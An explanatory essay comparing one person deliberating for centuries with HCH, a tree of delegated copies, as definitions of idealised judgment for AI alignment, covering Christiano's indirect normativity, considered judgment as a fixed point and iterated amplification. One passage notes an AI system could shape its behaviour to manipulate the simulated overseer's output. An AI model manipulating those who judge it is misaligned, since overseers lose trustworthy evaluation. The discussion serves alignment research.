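# Thinking for a very long time or delegating to copies of oneself: two models of idealised human reasoning

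## The question and the two procedures compared

Philosophers and AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act on what people want, often define a person's best judgment as the conclusion that person would reach under ideal conditions. These conditions usually include more time, information or help than anyone has in real life. Choosing them is called idealisation, and different choices may lead the same person to different conclusions.

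In the first model, long deliberation, a single person thinks about a question for far longer than a human lifetime, with continuous memory. In the second, the person hands parts of the question to copies. A copy is an exact duplicate of the person's mind at a chosen moment, which then thinks separately. Each copy can hand parts of its own task to further copies, and no one thinks for long. Paul Christiano named this arrangement HCH, an acronym that contains itself, in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). Both procedures are thought experiments, and people are interested in what answers they would give and whether those answers would agree.

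### The exchange of 2021

Some alignment researchers had come to speak of thinking for a very long time and delegating to copies of oneself as roughly interchangeable. In 2021 one of their colleagues asked why, prompted by a proposal from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra proposed that the field practise on AI models that already know more than the people supervising them. For example, the language model GPT-3 had probably absorbed enough medicine to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate their advice instead. Cotra suggested experiments in which people without expertise try to match experts' judgments, either with help from AI models or by splitting the problem among many people.

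John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that anyone had a general method for this, since business owners and their lawyers have struggled with much the same problem for centuries. Rohin Shah replied that one could let the non-expert think for a long time, and that this was a hope behind Christiano's iterated amplification. In that scheme, a person answers questions with help from many copies of the current AI system, developers train the system on those answers, and the process repeats. Wentworth objected that amplification adds people rather than giving any one person more time. Shah admitted that he had spoken loosely and said the hope was that a team of 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) copies of the non-expert could perhaps do as well as the expert. Wentworth saw no reason to expect HCH to give the benefits of a human thinking for a long time, and asked where that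 idea had come from.

Cotra answered with an example about buying a house. Adam Shimi pointed to Christiano's own early posts, which presented HCH as a specification of a person's enlightened judgment. Shah was not sure where he had picked up the idea, but guessed that it came from long comment threads between Christiano and others. Another participant had understood the hope to be that a big chain of short thinkers would divide the work well enough to be comparable to one long thinker. Christiano confirmed that this was what he had in mind, and added, "We don't know if all will go well."

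### Buying a house, alone and with copies

Cotra's buyer is open to hundreds of cities. Each has dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety, walkability and price per square foot. If there are 300 cities, with 30 neighbourhoods in each and 30 features to inspect in each neighbourhood, the buyer has 270,000 inspections to make. At one an hour, eight hours a day, with no days off, they would take about 92 years.

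With copies, the same search begins with 270,000 of them working at once, each inspecting one feature of one neighbourhood. The 30 copies assigned to each neighbourhood report to another copy, who forms an overall view of it. The 9,000 neighbourhoods then enter a knockout tournament, in which a copy compares two neighbourhoods and passes on the better one. Fourteen rounds reduce the 9,000 candidates to one. If every step takes an hour, the buyer has an answer after 16 hours. The copies work about 288,000 hours in total, so this procedure saves elapsed time but hardly any labour.

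But the minds in the two procedures know very different things along the way. The solitary buyer learns from the search. Around the fortieth city, the buyer may notice that nightlife has stopped mattering, or that a steep street is a problem only where it snows, and may reconsider earlier verdicts. A copy who spends an hour rating the nightlife of one neighbourhood can't learn this, and the copy who judges the final round sees only two candidates and some summaries. On the other hand, the copies all start with the same tastes, while a solitary buyer who starts at 30 judges the last city at 122 and may by then want quite different things from a house.

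Wentworth concluded from the example that the argument assumes problems factor, meaning that they break into parts people can work on separately. A respondent agreed, but said that for AI alignment, the question that has to factor is how good an AI system's proposed action is.

### How HCH works

The house search follows a fixed plan with three kinds of job. HCH is more general, because each copy decides how to divide its question. Christiano describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit.

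In a comment on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway reasonably asked how this ever produces an answer, since if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh will do the same. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that the procedure fails if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, because the result is an infinite tower of Hughs in which nobody does any work. A better strategy is for Hugh to answer the questions he can. When a question is too complicated, he splits it, puts each part to the machine separately, and works out the overall answer from the replies.

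Vaniver illustrates delegation with a mathematical conjecture. Hugh cannot prove it, but he sees that he could if he had three lemmas, A, B and C, so he asks a copy for each. The copy who receives A cannot prove it either, but could with three smaller lemmas. The copy who receives the first of those sees how to prove it and sends back the proof. Each copy returns its results to the one who asked, until Hugh can finish the proof or has to try another approach. A copy can also report that it made no progress, and Hugh can send down a record of the questions already asked so that a copy further down the tree notices when the inquiry is going in a circle. But copies in different branches don't communicate with each other, so the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

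Kennaway objected that if Hugh may only ask the machine questions smaller than his own, he gets the answer he would have reached unaided, only faster. This is close to what the defenders of HCH hope for, since Hugh would often need longer than a human life to reach that answer alone.

How much HCH could do depends on who the human is and how long each copy has to think. Rafael Harth, commenting on the same post, treats these as two parameters, which makes HCH a family of procedures. Harth also notes that a person who asks a question has to be paused until the answer comes back. The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano about a finite version with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 people and about three million years of thinking, though no one in it experiences more than a day. Christiano guessed that this was roughly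 enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along pointers, which let them refer to a piece of work without reading it. He added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

The table sets out how the two procedures differ.

| | Long deliberation | HCH |
|---|---|---|
| Who remembers what | One person remembers the whole inquiry, as far as human memory allows | Each copy remembers the person's life up to the moment of copying, its own question and the replies it received |
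| How long any one mind runs | Far longer than a human life | A short fixed period, such as an hour or a day, with a pause while other copies work |
| What passes between minds | Nothing, since there is only one mind | Questions go down and answers come back up |
| Who checks the result | The same person at a later time, who may have changed | The copy who asked the question, who sees the answer but not all the work behind it |
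| What happens to a change of mind | It stays with the person and affects everything that follows | It ends with the copy, unless the copy puts it into an answer |

A later extension, strong HCH, lets a person go back to the same copy more than once. This restores a little of the memory that the basic version lacks.

### Why anyone wants such an ideal

Christiano's first reason for proposing HCH was to define "a human's enlightened judgment". He called it the best way he knew to do so precisely, though he also thought it had plenty of problems. A definition based on long deliberation leaves a good deal unspecified. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano remarked that it is not really clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means. The definition would have to specify where the person lives, whom they talk to and what keeps them sane. HCH avoids these questions because each person in it thinks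 for only an ordinary day or hour. Christiano's earlier notion of considered judgment has the same recursive form. In it, a person thinks for a few days and can look up their own considered judgment on any other question.

In *Epistemology of HCH*, Shimi compares HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, which equates a person's real wishes with the wishes that person would have after learning all the facts, weighing every option without hurry and gaining enough self-knowledge to notice their own biases. This definition doesn't specify how to work out those wishes. HCH at least supplies a structure that an engineer could try to approximate, which is why an intermediary alignment scheme is one of the three things Shimi thinks HCH can be. But as Shimi observed in the exchange with Wentworth, someone who defines HCH has to argue that it matches what the person would decide after thinking for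 a long time, whereas someone who defines coherent extrapolated volition can simply stipulate the match.

The second reason is that an AI system that answers questions on someone's behalf needs a standard for good answers, even on questions where that person cannot tell good answers from bad ones unaided. One possible standard is that the system should say what HCH would say. *Epistemology of HCH* describes this as the main use of HCH, and as the aim of both iterated amplification and debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

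Nobody can build HCH itself, so Christiano also defined versions that developers could build. In one, a prediction algorithm replaces the perfect copies and predicts what the human would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. This version cannot be more capable than the algorithm. Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable, or whether it would keep reflecting the human's judgment, and he saw some tension between the two. A more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to serve that human's interests.

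### What the defenders conceded

When Wentworth pressed the point, Shah said that the equivalence did not need to be literally true. An argument for safety needs only the weaker claim that a large team of non-expert copies could together be as capable as an expert. Shah called the idea of one agent thinking for a long time "mostly an intuition pump", a thought experiment that makes a claim feel plausible without proving it. Wentworth found the weaker claim more sensible. He said that talk of a human thinking for a long time suggests a structural equivalence that does not exist, and Shah agreed. Wentworth described HCH as more like an infinite bureaucracy, in which the total thinking time may be long although nobody thinks for long.

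For supervising AI systems, the concession probably matters little. Researchers can give a team of non-experts a task that experts have already done, withhold the experts' answers, and see how close the team comes. Enlightened judgment is harder to test because no expert already knows what a given person would value after enough reflection, so nobody can mark HCH's answer right or wrong. The case for trusting HCH therefore has to rest on the quality of the procedure, and the claim that it works like one person thinking for a very long time was a large part of that case. It is also not obvious that long deliberation should be the standard. People who talk about a human thinking for a long time presume that the thinker stays aligned, and Christiano warned that neither letting a human live for 10,000 years nor building HCH would automatically ensure this.

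The choice between the two procedures therefore depends on four disputes. Long deliberation requires a mind that can run for centuries without breaking down or coming to care about things its owner would have rejected at the outset, and it is doubtful that a human mind can. HCH requires that hard questions can be divided into pieces that someone can handle in a day while knowing little about the rest, and Wentworth and others think many cannot. Copies of one person also share that person's blind spots, so consulting more of them might catch mistakes or might only repeat them. Finally, if the ideal reasoner's conclusions define good judgment, it is hard to say what would make one ideal reasoner better than another.

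## The case for one person thinking without limit

The case for long deliberation starts from the fact that people can want things that would harm them. In an example from a LessWrong survey by crazy88 and a co-author, someone wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, but it holds bleach. Their good therefore can't simply be whatever they want. It might instead be what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it properly. Several philosophers have developed this idea since the nineteenth century, and each imagined one person who has the desires, takes in the facts and reaches the verdict.

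### Ideal advisors from Sidgwick to Railton

In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every action open to him. Foresight alone is not enough, because a smoker can know the statistics on lung cancer and remain unmoved. Sidgwick idealises the man's foresight and imagination but gives him no extra time to think.

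John Rawls proposed in 1971 that a person's good is the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection, reviewing what it would be like to carry out each plan in light of all the relevant facts. He accepted that real people should stop deliberating once finding a better plan is no longer worth the effort. Someone with unlimited time never has to stop for that reason, so long deliberation is roughly Rawls's procedure without that limit.

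In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly recalls the relevant information at the moments when it could affect the desire. For example, someone who grew up poor may go on hoarding money long after they have plenty. Learning once that they have enough might change nothing, but remembering it every time the urge comes might gradually weaken the urge. Brandt also excluded rewards, punishments and appeals to anyone's prestige, so that only the information could change the desire. Of the historical accounts, his is the closest to long deliberation, because the desire has to weaken in the same person who recalls the information.

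In John Harsanyi's 1982 version, a person's rational wants are the preferences they would have if they knew every relevant fact, always reasoned carefully, and were in the frame of mind best suited to choosing rationally. The third condition rules out preferences formed in panic or exhaustion, even well-informed ones.

All these accounts face a puzzle, which crazy88 and the co-author illustrate with someone who wants to see a film. That person should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them already knows, so doesn't want to look it up. Peter Railton avoided the problem in 1986 by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. The informed self has complete and vivid knowledge of the actual person and their circumstances, and makes no mistakes in reasoning or in choosing means to ends. Railton's example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who feels ill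 and craves milk, which would make him worse. An informed Lonnie, who doesn't need a drink himself, would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Connie Rosati later called such views ideal advisor theories.

None of these philosophers requires centuries of thought. Thinking for a long time is a way for a human being to approach the state they describe, since nobody could quickly and vividly imagine every life open to them. But the theories do seem to require a single reasoner. To prefer a life at sea to a life in a monastery, someone has to appreciate both. Two people who each appreciate one can't make the comparison without some further method for combining their reports.

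David Sobel argued in 1994 that even one idealised reasoner amounts to several advisors, because the person's outlook changes over time and the advisor at one moment may disagree with the advisor a year later. As crazy88 and the co-author explain, picking one moment looks arbitrary, and combining the verdicts requires some rule for trading one off against another. Anyone who says that all the advisors would agree has to show why. Sobel also doubted that a person could experience so many lives and stay sane, which bears on whether long deliberation damages the thinker.

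### Christiano's proposal of 2012

Whether anyone could carry out the idealisation may not matter to a philosopher defining what is good for someone, but it matters a great deal to someone designing an AI system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, replied to the survey by comparing the problem to chess. Telling a programmer that the program should make "good moves" is no help, but defining a good move by the winning positions it leads to is very useful, because a computer with unlimited power could then play perfectly and a real one can approximate perfect play. Yudkowsky thought ideal advisor theories were attractive because they suggest a similar recipe: take a model of how someone makes decisions, add true information, give it more knowledge of itself and run it for longer. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm also recommended theories of this kind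 to designers of AI systems, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012).

In the same year Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write the recipe out in full. Indirect normativity, according to the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, is the approach of specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value in ideal circumstances. Christiano later put the general idea as a formula in *Indirect decision theory*. The utility of a possible world *w* is

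*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection,

and the AI system should choose the action with the highest expected *U*. The proposal of 2012 specifies the process of reflection.

Nobody could scan a brain in enough detail to copy it, so Christiano suggested collecting a great deal of data on how a chosen person responds to what they see and hear, then defining a model of that person as the simplest mathematical model that fits all of it. A crude model would get some responses wrong, and a list of every response would be far from simple. With enough data, the simplest model that fits might well be an emulation of the person's brain. Nobody has to find this model, because the proposal only has to define it.

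The definition then places the person in a virtual room with a terminal connected to an idealised computer, which has as much memory and speed as the person could use. They can run any program on it. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, they can even use it to create copies of themselves. So the best-known formal version of long deliberation already allows delegation. It still counts as long deliberation because one person decides whether to use copies, what to ask them and what to conclude.

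The person may think for centuries or longer, because the AI system only has to reason about how the simulation would come out, not run it. Similarly, nobody could count the primes below 10<sup>1000</sup>, but mathematicians can use the prime number theorem to estimate that there are about 4.3 × 10<sup>996</sup> of them. It is much less clear whether anyone could predict a person's conclusions after centuries of thought in this way. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader worried that the AI system would have to run the simulation after all, and might consume the universe to get the computing power.

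Summaries usually describe the person's final output as a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, but participants in the original discussion pointed out that a single number would be enough. With an unlimited computer, the person can model the outside world, including the AI system and its actions, and report how well things go there. The AI system then tries to make that number as high as possible. The person doesn't need to have worked out all of moral philosophy. Christiano later remarked that an indirect instruction, such as telling the system to ask people what they want when the time comes, is much less fragile than a full statement of human values.

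Christiano claimed only that his proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that a system could pursue it without any restrictions and the result would not obviously be a disaster. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. When he announced the essay, he said that nobody would want to run an AI system with these values, but that a precise definition allows critics to make precise objections. He also argued that people facing a possible catastrophe should spend their effort on surviving it and leave the philosophy to a hypothetical person with more time.

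Christiano explained why the reflection should run for so long in a later exchange with a researcher who hoped to infer people's values directly from their behaviour. They discussed a committee whose members have different aims. If the members haven't yet found a good compromise, an observer can't infer one from their past decisions, and can only learn what they would settle on by predicting how their discussions would continue. Christiano would let deliberation go on until he expected more thinking to change little. He saw it as an advantage that this requires no theory of how the mind works, only predictions of what it would conclude.

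Convergence would also answer Sobel's point about advisors at different times, since the advisors would all agree after a certain date. But it is only an assumption that people would converge, and nobody has seen a person reflect for long enough to test it. Some people might keep changing their minds for ever, and others might stop because they had become stubborn, which from outside would look the same as having found the answer.

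### What a single mind can do

The philosophers from Sidgwick to Railton assumed a single mind, so they had little reason to argue for one. Now that HCH offers an alternative, the choice needs a defence, and a single mind seems to have four advantages.

A single mind can combine things it learned years apart. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, mostly alone, and announced a proof in 1993 that turned out to have a gap. In September 1994, close to giving up, he saw that he could use the method that was failing to fix another one, which he had abandoned three years earlier. If two copies of Wiles had each spent a day on one of the methods, each might have correctly reported that it didn't work, and nobody would have known to combine them.

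The same story also shows the limits of the argument, since Wiles noticed the gap only because of a referee's questions. Human memory is also finite. Someone 3,000 years into an inquiry who looks up their notes from the second century is in much the same position as a copy reading another copy's report. A defender could idealise the person's memory as well, but each improvement makes the thinker less like the human whose judgment was in question.

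Long experience also produces skills that people can't put into words. A chess master sees at a glance which moves deserve attention, and usually can't explain how. A copy in HCH starts with the person's existing skills and has only a day or an hour to add to them, which is why cousin_it doubted that such copies could get far with calculus. Someone who thinks for centuries could master calculus and then the mathematics built on it.

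But practice improves intuition only where people find out whether they were right. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it can be trusted only in fairly regular environments where people can learn the regularities from feedback. The person in Christiano's room could practise mathematics indefinitely, because the computer can check proofs. But they would have no way to find out in the room that they had misjudged what makes a life good. On questions of value, a thousand years of practice might make them very confident but no more skilled, so this argument is weakest on the questions for which people most want an ideal reasoner.

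A third advantage concerns authority. If Anna eventually answers her own question, nobody has imposed a stranger's values on her. Every change of mind along the way was hers, and with a good enough memory she could say what led to each one. This has some force, but continuous memory doesn't guarantee continuous values. Sobel suggested that an idealised self might see its ordinary counterpart's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and decide that the counterpart would be better off dead. A copy of Anna who has existed for an hour is also far more like the Anna who asked than Anna herself will be after 10,000 years. If an answer gets its authority from how closely the answerer resembles the person who asked, HCH has the stronger claim to it. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that hypothetical selves can't tell people what to value unless people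 choose to let them. On that view, neither procedure has authority until Anna grants it.

The last advantage is that nobody needs to know in advance how to divide the question. HCH works only if each copy can find useful sub-questions and recognise good answers to them. A person thinking alone can follow a hunch, drop it for a decade and come back to it, without ever stating what the parts of the problem are. The person in the 2012 proposal can also divide the question if that would help, since the computer can run copies in any arrangement, including HCH. They can therefore use any method available to HCH and many others, which is probably the best argument for long deliberation as far as capability goes. The argument assumes that they remain sane and keep caring about the original question, because no one else can overrule them.

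### Objections to the 2012 proposal

Someone has to choose the person, the age at which the simulation begins, the surroundings and the length of the run. A LessWrong reader observed that the proposal would fail with a sufficiently foolish person, and asked how anyone could be confident that a reasonably intelligent one is clever enough. Choosing the surroundings also raises moral questions. Hungry people tend to be less generous and to think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the simulation. But people care about those who don't have enough to eat partly because they know what hunger is like, and someone who hasn't felt it for 500 years may stop giving it much weight. Whoever writes the definition has to settle in advance questions that the reflection was supposed to settle.

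These choices would matter little if nearly everyone reached the same conclusions from nearly any starting point. Otherwise they could matter a lot, because a powerful AI system that pursues a slightly wrong goal as hard as it can may produce a very different world than one pursuing the right goal would.

The person is also in a situation no human has been in. They live in a simulated room with a computer that could not exist, and they can probably work out that their answer will determine what an AI system does to the real world. They might answer strategically, or be too frightened to answer. The AI system might also influence them. If the person models the outside world in order to judge it, the model includes the AI system, which could then choose its behaviour to get an output that is easy to satisfy. One participant in the discussion replied that the simulation should take no input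 from the AI system, and that the person shouldn't model the system until they know how to do so safely. This makes the proposal's safety depend on the person's caution.

In *an argument against indirect normativity*, a LessWrong member reported another objection, which Christiano had agreed was serious. The member left out the details because they involved "basilisks", a subject the forum banned at the time. A basilisk is roughly a threat that works on people only because they think about whoever might be making it. The replies discussed blackmail, so the worry was presumably that a person with an unlimited computer could model hostile minds well enough to become a target for them. One respondent replied that anyone who can foresee such a problem today could also foresee it inside the simulation and refuse to bargain until they were ready. Another thought that blackmail threatened many AI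 designs, not just this one.

Christiano moved towards less ambitious idealisations. *Superintelligence 21* quotes his plan for an "approval-directed" system, which takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. The overseer judges one action at a time and never has to produce a complete account of what is valuable. In the exchange about the committee, Christiano agreed that no known technique could build a system that pursues such an abstractly defined goal, and said the approach should be "at best plan B" if methods with more direct feedback failed.

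About ten years after the original essay, Christiano described two weaknesses in it. The more basic one was that an AI system might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. The second, which he considered less serious, was that the hypothetical people are so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different conclusions from ours. He now preferred to define utility through the judgments of people living ordinary lives in the real world while an AI system protects them. Each person would say what they want for their own future, and could hand the decision on to a later person. Ideally, none of them could tell from their surroundings that they were hypothetical people whose job was to define a utility function.

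A commenter asked how anyone would get such a person's opinion about the present, since the person would be thinking about their own life. Putting a copy of them in a virtual room and explaining the situation would bring back the original problem. Christiano answered that each person would evaluate only their own future, but he doubted that the strictest form of this could work. As people grew wiser, they might realise that something in their past had gone badly wrong. If they reported it, the AI system would steer towards a different history in which they would never exist, so they would have a strong reason to keep quiet. He said it wasn't clear how to handle that.

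## The case for delegating to copies

To predict how long a flight will take, someone has to judge how good the crew is, what the weather will do and how busy the destination airport will be. To judge the crew, they have to judge each of its members. Anyone who already had the right answers to these smaller questions would find the large one fairly easy. Christiano bases his definition of considered judgment on this observation in an early essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*.

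### Considered judgment as a fixed point

Christiano represents questions and answers as computer files of at most one gigabyte each. J is a function that takes any question and immediately returns an answer. A person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. They can write programs, run experiments, consult a friend and ask J as many questions as they like. The answer they write at the end is R[Q J]. The person and their surroundings start out the same whatever the question is.

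Doing this for every possible question produces a new function, R[J]. It should be at least as good as J, because the person could always copy out J's answer. If the two functions are the same, so that

J = R[J],

then J is the person's considered judgment. Someone who reconsiders any one answer with access to all the others finds nothing to change. Mathematicians call such a J a fixed point. Christiano identifies it with reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgments agree and further reflection changes neither.

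It isn't obvious that such a J exists. Suppose that on one yes-or-no question, the person looks up J's answer to it and gives the opposite. Then neither a definite yes nor a definite no from J can match the person's answer. But J may also answer at random. If J returns yes with probability *p*, the person answers yes with probability 1 − *p*, and the two probabilities are equal when *p* = 1/2.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees at least one randomised solution. For a single yes-or-no question, we can plot the chance that J returns yes on the horizontal axis and the chance that the person then answers yes on the vertical axis. This gives a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two chances are equal.

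The general case has the same form in more dimensions. There are finitely many files of up to a gigabyte (the number has about 2.4 billion digits), so a randomised J is a finite table of probabilities. The person can consult J only finitely many times in a few days, so a slight change to the table only slightly changes the probability of each answer. Brouwer's theorem implies that any continuous rule for turning such tables into such tables leaves at least one unchanged.

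There may be more than one fixed point. Suppose Ann and Ben vouch for each other and there is no other evidence about either. To decide whether Ann is reliable, the person looks up whether Ben is, and vice versa. A J on which both are reliable is a fixed point, and so is one on which neither is. This can happen because each question depends on the other. If every line of sub-questions ends in one that the person can answer unaided, the questions are well-founded, and those answers determine all the others.

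In the comments on HCH, cousin_it asked whether some solutions might be weird, such as an irrational conviction that God exists for reasons nobody can communicate. Christiano agreed that there is a class of solutions when the questions aren't well-founded, and said that ruling out any bad ones takes work. An extreme case would be an answer that spreads from question to question like a virus.

### What a person could do with J

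The quality of considered judgment depends on how the person uses J. In chess, they could use it to find out whether White can force a win. When it is White's turn, the person asks J, for each legal move, whether White wins from the resulting position, and White can force a win if any answer is yes. When it is Black's turn, every answer has to be yes. The person can recognise checkmate without J, so the answers are right at the end of the game, and therefore one turn earlier, and so on back to the first move. However, positions can repeat, and if the person overlooks this, the answer for a position can depend on itself. J might then give any result, when the right one is a draw. Limiting the length of the game and including the number of moves so far in each question would prevent this.

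Most questions don't divide this neatly. For one like "How could I best get to the moon?", Christiano suggests brute-force search. The person splits all possible proposals into two groups, asks J for the best proposal in each, and compares the two. The split can be crude, such as by the proposal's first letter, or sensible, such as by its source of energy. The person only has to tell which of two proposals is better. There are about 10<sup>143</sup> ways to fill 100 characters with letters and spaces, but halving them 476 times leaves only one. The person can search in the same way for flaws in a design, or for better ways to search.

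In another version, the person makes a best guess, then puts the original question to J and keeps whichever answer is better. Suppose the person's own search finds the best proposal with a small probability *e*, and J returns it with probability *p*. The person then keeps the best proposal with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*. At a fixed point this must equal *p*, which is possible only if *p* = 1. So as long as the person has any chance of finding the best proposal, their considered judgment is certain to contain it. Christiano warns that this is dangerous, because the same algebra applies to a bad proposal that merely looks better than all the others.

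The person can also ask J how to approach a question, how to weigh the evidence and what they might have overlooked. Someone who has to decide whether a bridge is safe but knows no engineering could first ask how to check one. The reply would reflect several days of thought about that question alone.

J also lets a person carry out very long computations by doing one step and asking J for the result of the rest. To add up the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, each copy receives a running total and the next number, adds the two, and passes on the new total. After a million steps, the answer, 500,000,500,000, is passed back to the first person, and nobody has done more than one addition. This works for any computation that fits in a gigabyte of memory and eventually stops.

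Christiano concludes that a person with these techniques could probably arrive at physics as good as today's by considering all possible theories and thinking through each consideration in unlimited detail. J provides no new observations, so nobody could use it to work out exactly how much Mars weighs. Christiano doubts this matters much, because the right answer to "What should I do?" may be to run an experiment.

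### Standing in for J with a prediction algorithm

Nobody has J, but Christiano describes how a very good prediction algorithm could take its place. The algorithm reads a log of questions and answers and predicts the next entry. To look up J(Q), the system takes the algorithm's prediction of what would follow if Q were added to the log. In 1% of cases, the system also generates a random question, the person spends a few days on it with access to the algorithm's predictions, and the system adds the question and the person's answer to the log. If the algorithm predicts perfectly, its output for any question is what the person would answer with access to its outputs, which is the definition of considered judgment.

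But nearly all random files are gibberish, so an algorithm could predict 99.999% of the answers correctly and still be wrong about every question that makes sense. The person would also have reason to be suspicious if 100,000 coin flips spelled out a question about scientific method. Christiano's solution is to have the algorithm predict the questions as well. The person then practises on questions drawn from the algorithm's forecast of what someone will actually ask J. This scheme needs no copies, because one person answers an occasional question and the algorithm predicts their answers to the rest.

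### HCH and strong HCH

HCH satisfies the same kind of equation as considered judgment, with HCH in place of J and often less time for each answer. It can also be built in stages. H<sub>0</sub> is the person alone, H<sub>1</sub> is the person who can consult H<sub>0</sub>, H<sub>2</sub> is the person who can consult H<sub>1</sub>, and so on. On well-founded questions the stages eventually agree. For example, H<sub>5</sub> and every later stage can correctly judge a chess position that is at most five turns from the end. With the contrary person, who always gives the opposite answer, the stages alternate between yes and no forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the equation has a solution, but building HCH in stages may not reach it.

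In basic HCH, anyone with a follow-up question has to start again with a new copy, whereas in strong HCH they can return to one who remembers the conversation. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, describes how this could work. Each reply comes with a pointer, a reference to the copy as it was just after replying. Earlier pointers keep working, so the person can ask a copy a leading question, see what happens, and then go back to the copy as it was before that question and ask a neutral one. They can also send a pointer to someone else, who can consult the same copy.

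Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes a different version of strong HCH, in which the copies talk to each other directly and share an external memory. In one of Zhu's test cases, a person who knows no calculus has to work out how to build a rocket. It is hard to see how the copies would accumulate the necessary knowledge in weak HCH, Zhu's name for the basic version. In strong HCH, the knowledge could build up in the shared memory, with each copy contributing a little, like an ant in a colony. Zhu was still somewhat confused about how this would work in detail.

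According to Zhu, strong HCH escapes the limits of weak HCH because it can carry out any computation. But Ought argues that recursion is enough to carry out any computation if copies can use pointers to data. A copy can then pass on a list of a million items without reading it, or carry out one step of a larger program while looking only at the part it needs. So the main thing strong HCH adds is probably a copy's unwritten understanding. For example, a copy that has spent a day studying a long contract can answer a tenth question about it without rereading it. However, a person could keep going back to one copy until that copy had thought for centuries, which would amount to long deliberation.

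### A tree of ten levels

In cousin_it's ten-level tree, where each person has a day and ten questions, the number of people is

1 + 10 + 10<sup>2</sup> + … + 10<sup>9</sup> = (10<sup>10</sup> − 1)/9 = 1,111,111,111.

Nine in ten of them are on the lowest level, where they have nobody to consult.

The tree allows a choice between speed and letting each piece of work build on the previous one. Any line from top to bottom passes through ten people and contains at most ten days of thought, so if everyone asks all ten questions at once, the whole inquiry takes ten days. Someone who waits for the first answer before writing the second question can use what they have learned. If everyone does this, the inquiry takes about three million years, and the last person to start work may depend on nearly everything that went before.

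Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, a step that historically took roughly 250 years. Spread over 250 years, the tree's labour would equal about 12,000 people thinking every day, which seems ample. It is less clear how much one person could do in a single day. cousin_it asked Christiano to describe a typical day at each level of the tree, but Christiano didn't reply. Without that description, it is hard to tell whether the people at the bottom would be doing physics or still struggling with its vocabulary.

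### How each procedure can imitate the other

A lone thinker with enough time can do all the work in the tree. They begin as the person at the top, write down the first sub-question and set everything else aside. They then take the place of the copy who would receive that sub-question, and may write down a further sub-question in turn. When they reach a question they can answer unaided, they record the answer, go back up a level and continue from their notes. At any moment they need only the notes on the path from the top of the tree to the current question, so ten sets are enough for ten levels.

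This imitation works only if the thinker can last three million years and answer each question as a fresh copy would. After the first million years, they will have worked through about 365 million questions, and they can't return at will to the state of mind they had on the first morning. Their answers may be better as a result, but they won't be the ones HCH would give. An exact imitation would have to reset the thinker's memory before each new question, which is effectively the same as giving each question to a new copy.

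Copies can imitate a lone thinker by working in relay. In the simplest example from Ought, three workers have 15 minutes each and know how many turns remain. The first receives the problem and leaves notes for the second, who leaves notes for the third, who writes the answer. At this rate, a working year of 2,000 hours would take 8,000 turns. Zhu extends the idea from one long thinker to teams of them, then to teams of teams, and eventually to an economy as large as that of the United States. A relay also fits inside the ten-level tree. The person at the top asks one copy to make some progress, passes its notes to the next, and continues through all ten copies. Each copy does the same with the level below.

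The relay works only if a copy can write down whatever its successor will need, and the successor can take it in and still have time to add something. A copy that reads for ten of its 15 minutes at 250 words a minute gets through 2,500 words. A researcher ten years into a problem knows far more than that, and much of that knowledge is a sense of which approaches are worth trying. With good cross-references a copy needn't read everything, but it still has to recognise which page matters. Researchers have run experiments on how often notes can pass on what is needed.

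So HCH and long deliberation can imitate each other only under demanding conditions. A lone thinker has to remain unchanged by the work, and a chain of copies has to pass on in writing everything the work would have taught one person.

### Fresh minds and steps that anyone can check

The strongest argument for copies is that people know a good deal about how a human mind copes with a day's work and nothing about how it would cope with ten thousand years. Everyone in HCH is the same person on the same morning, with the same energy and concerns. Their day is close to an ordinary working day, except that they know they are copies and some of the questions are odd. Nobody in the tree works long enough to go mad from isolation or lose interest in what they used to care about.

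This also makes the basic step testable, whereas nobody can run a comparable test of someone's ten-thousandth year of thought. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano says a key feature of the definition is that anyone who can compute J can find R[Q J] by giving the person a few days. Observers could give someone a stand-in for J and watch how they handle a misleading reply.

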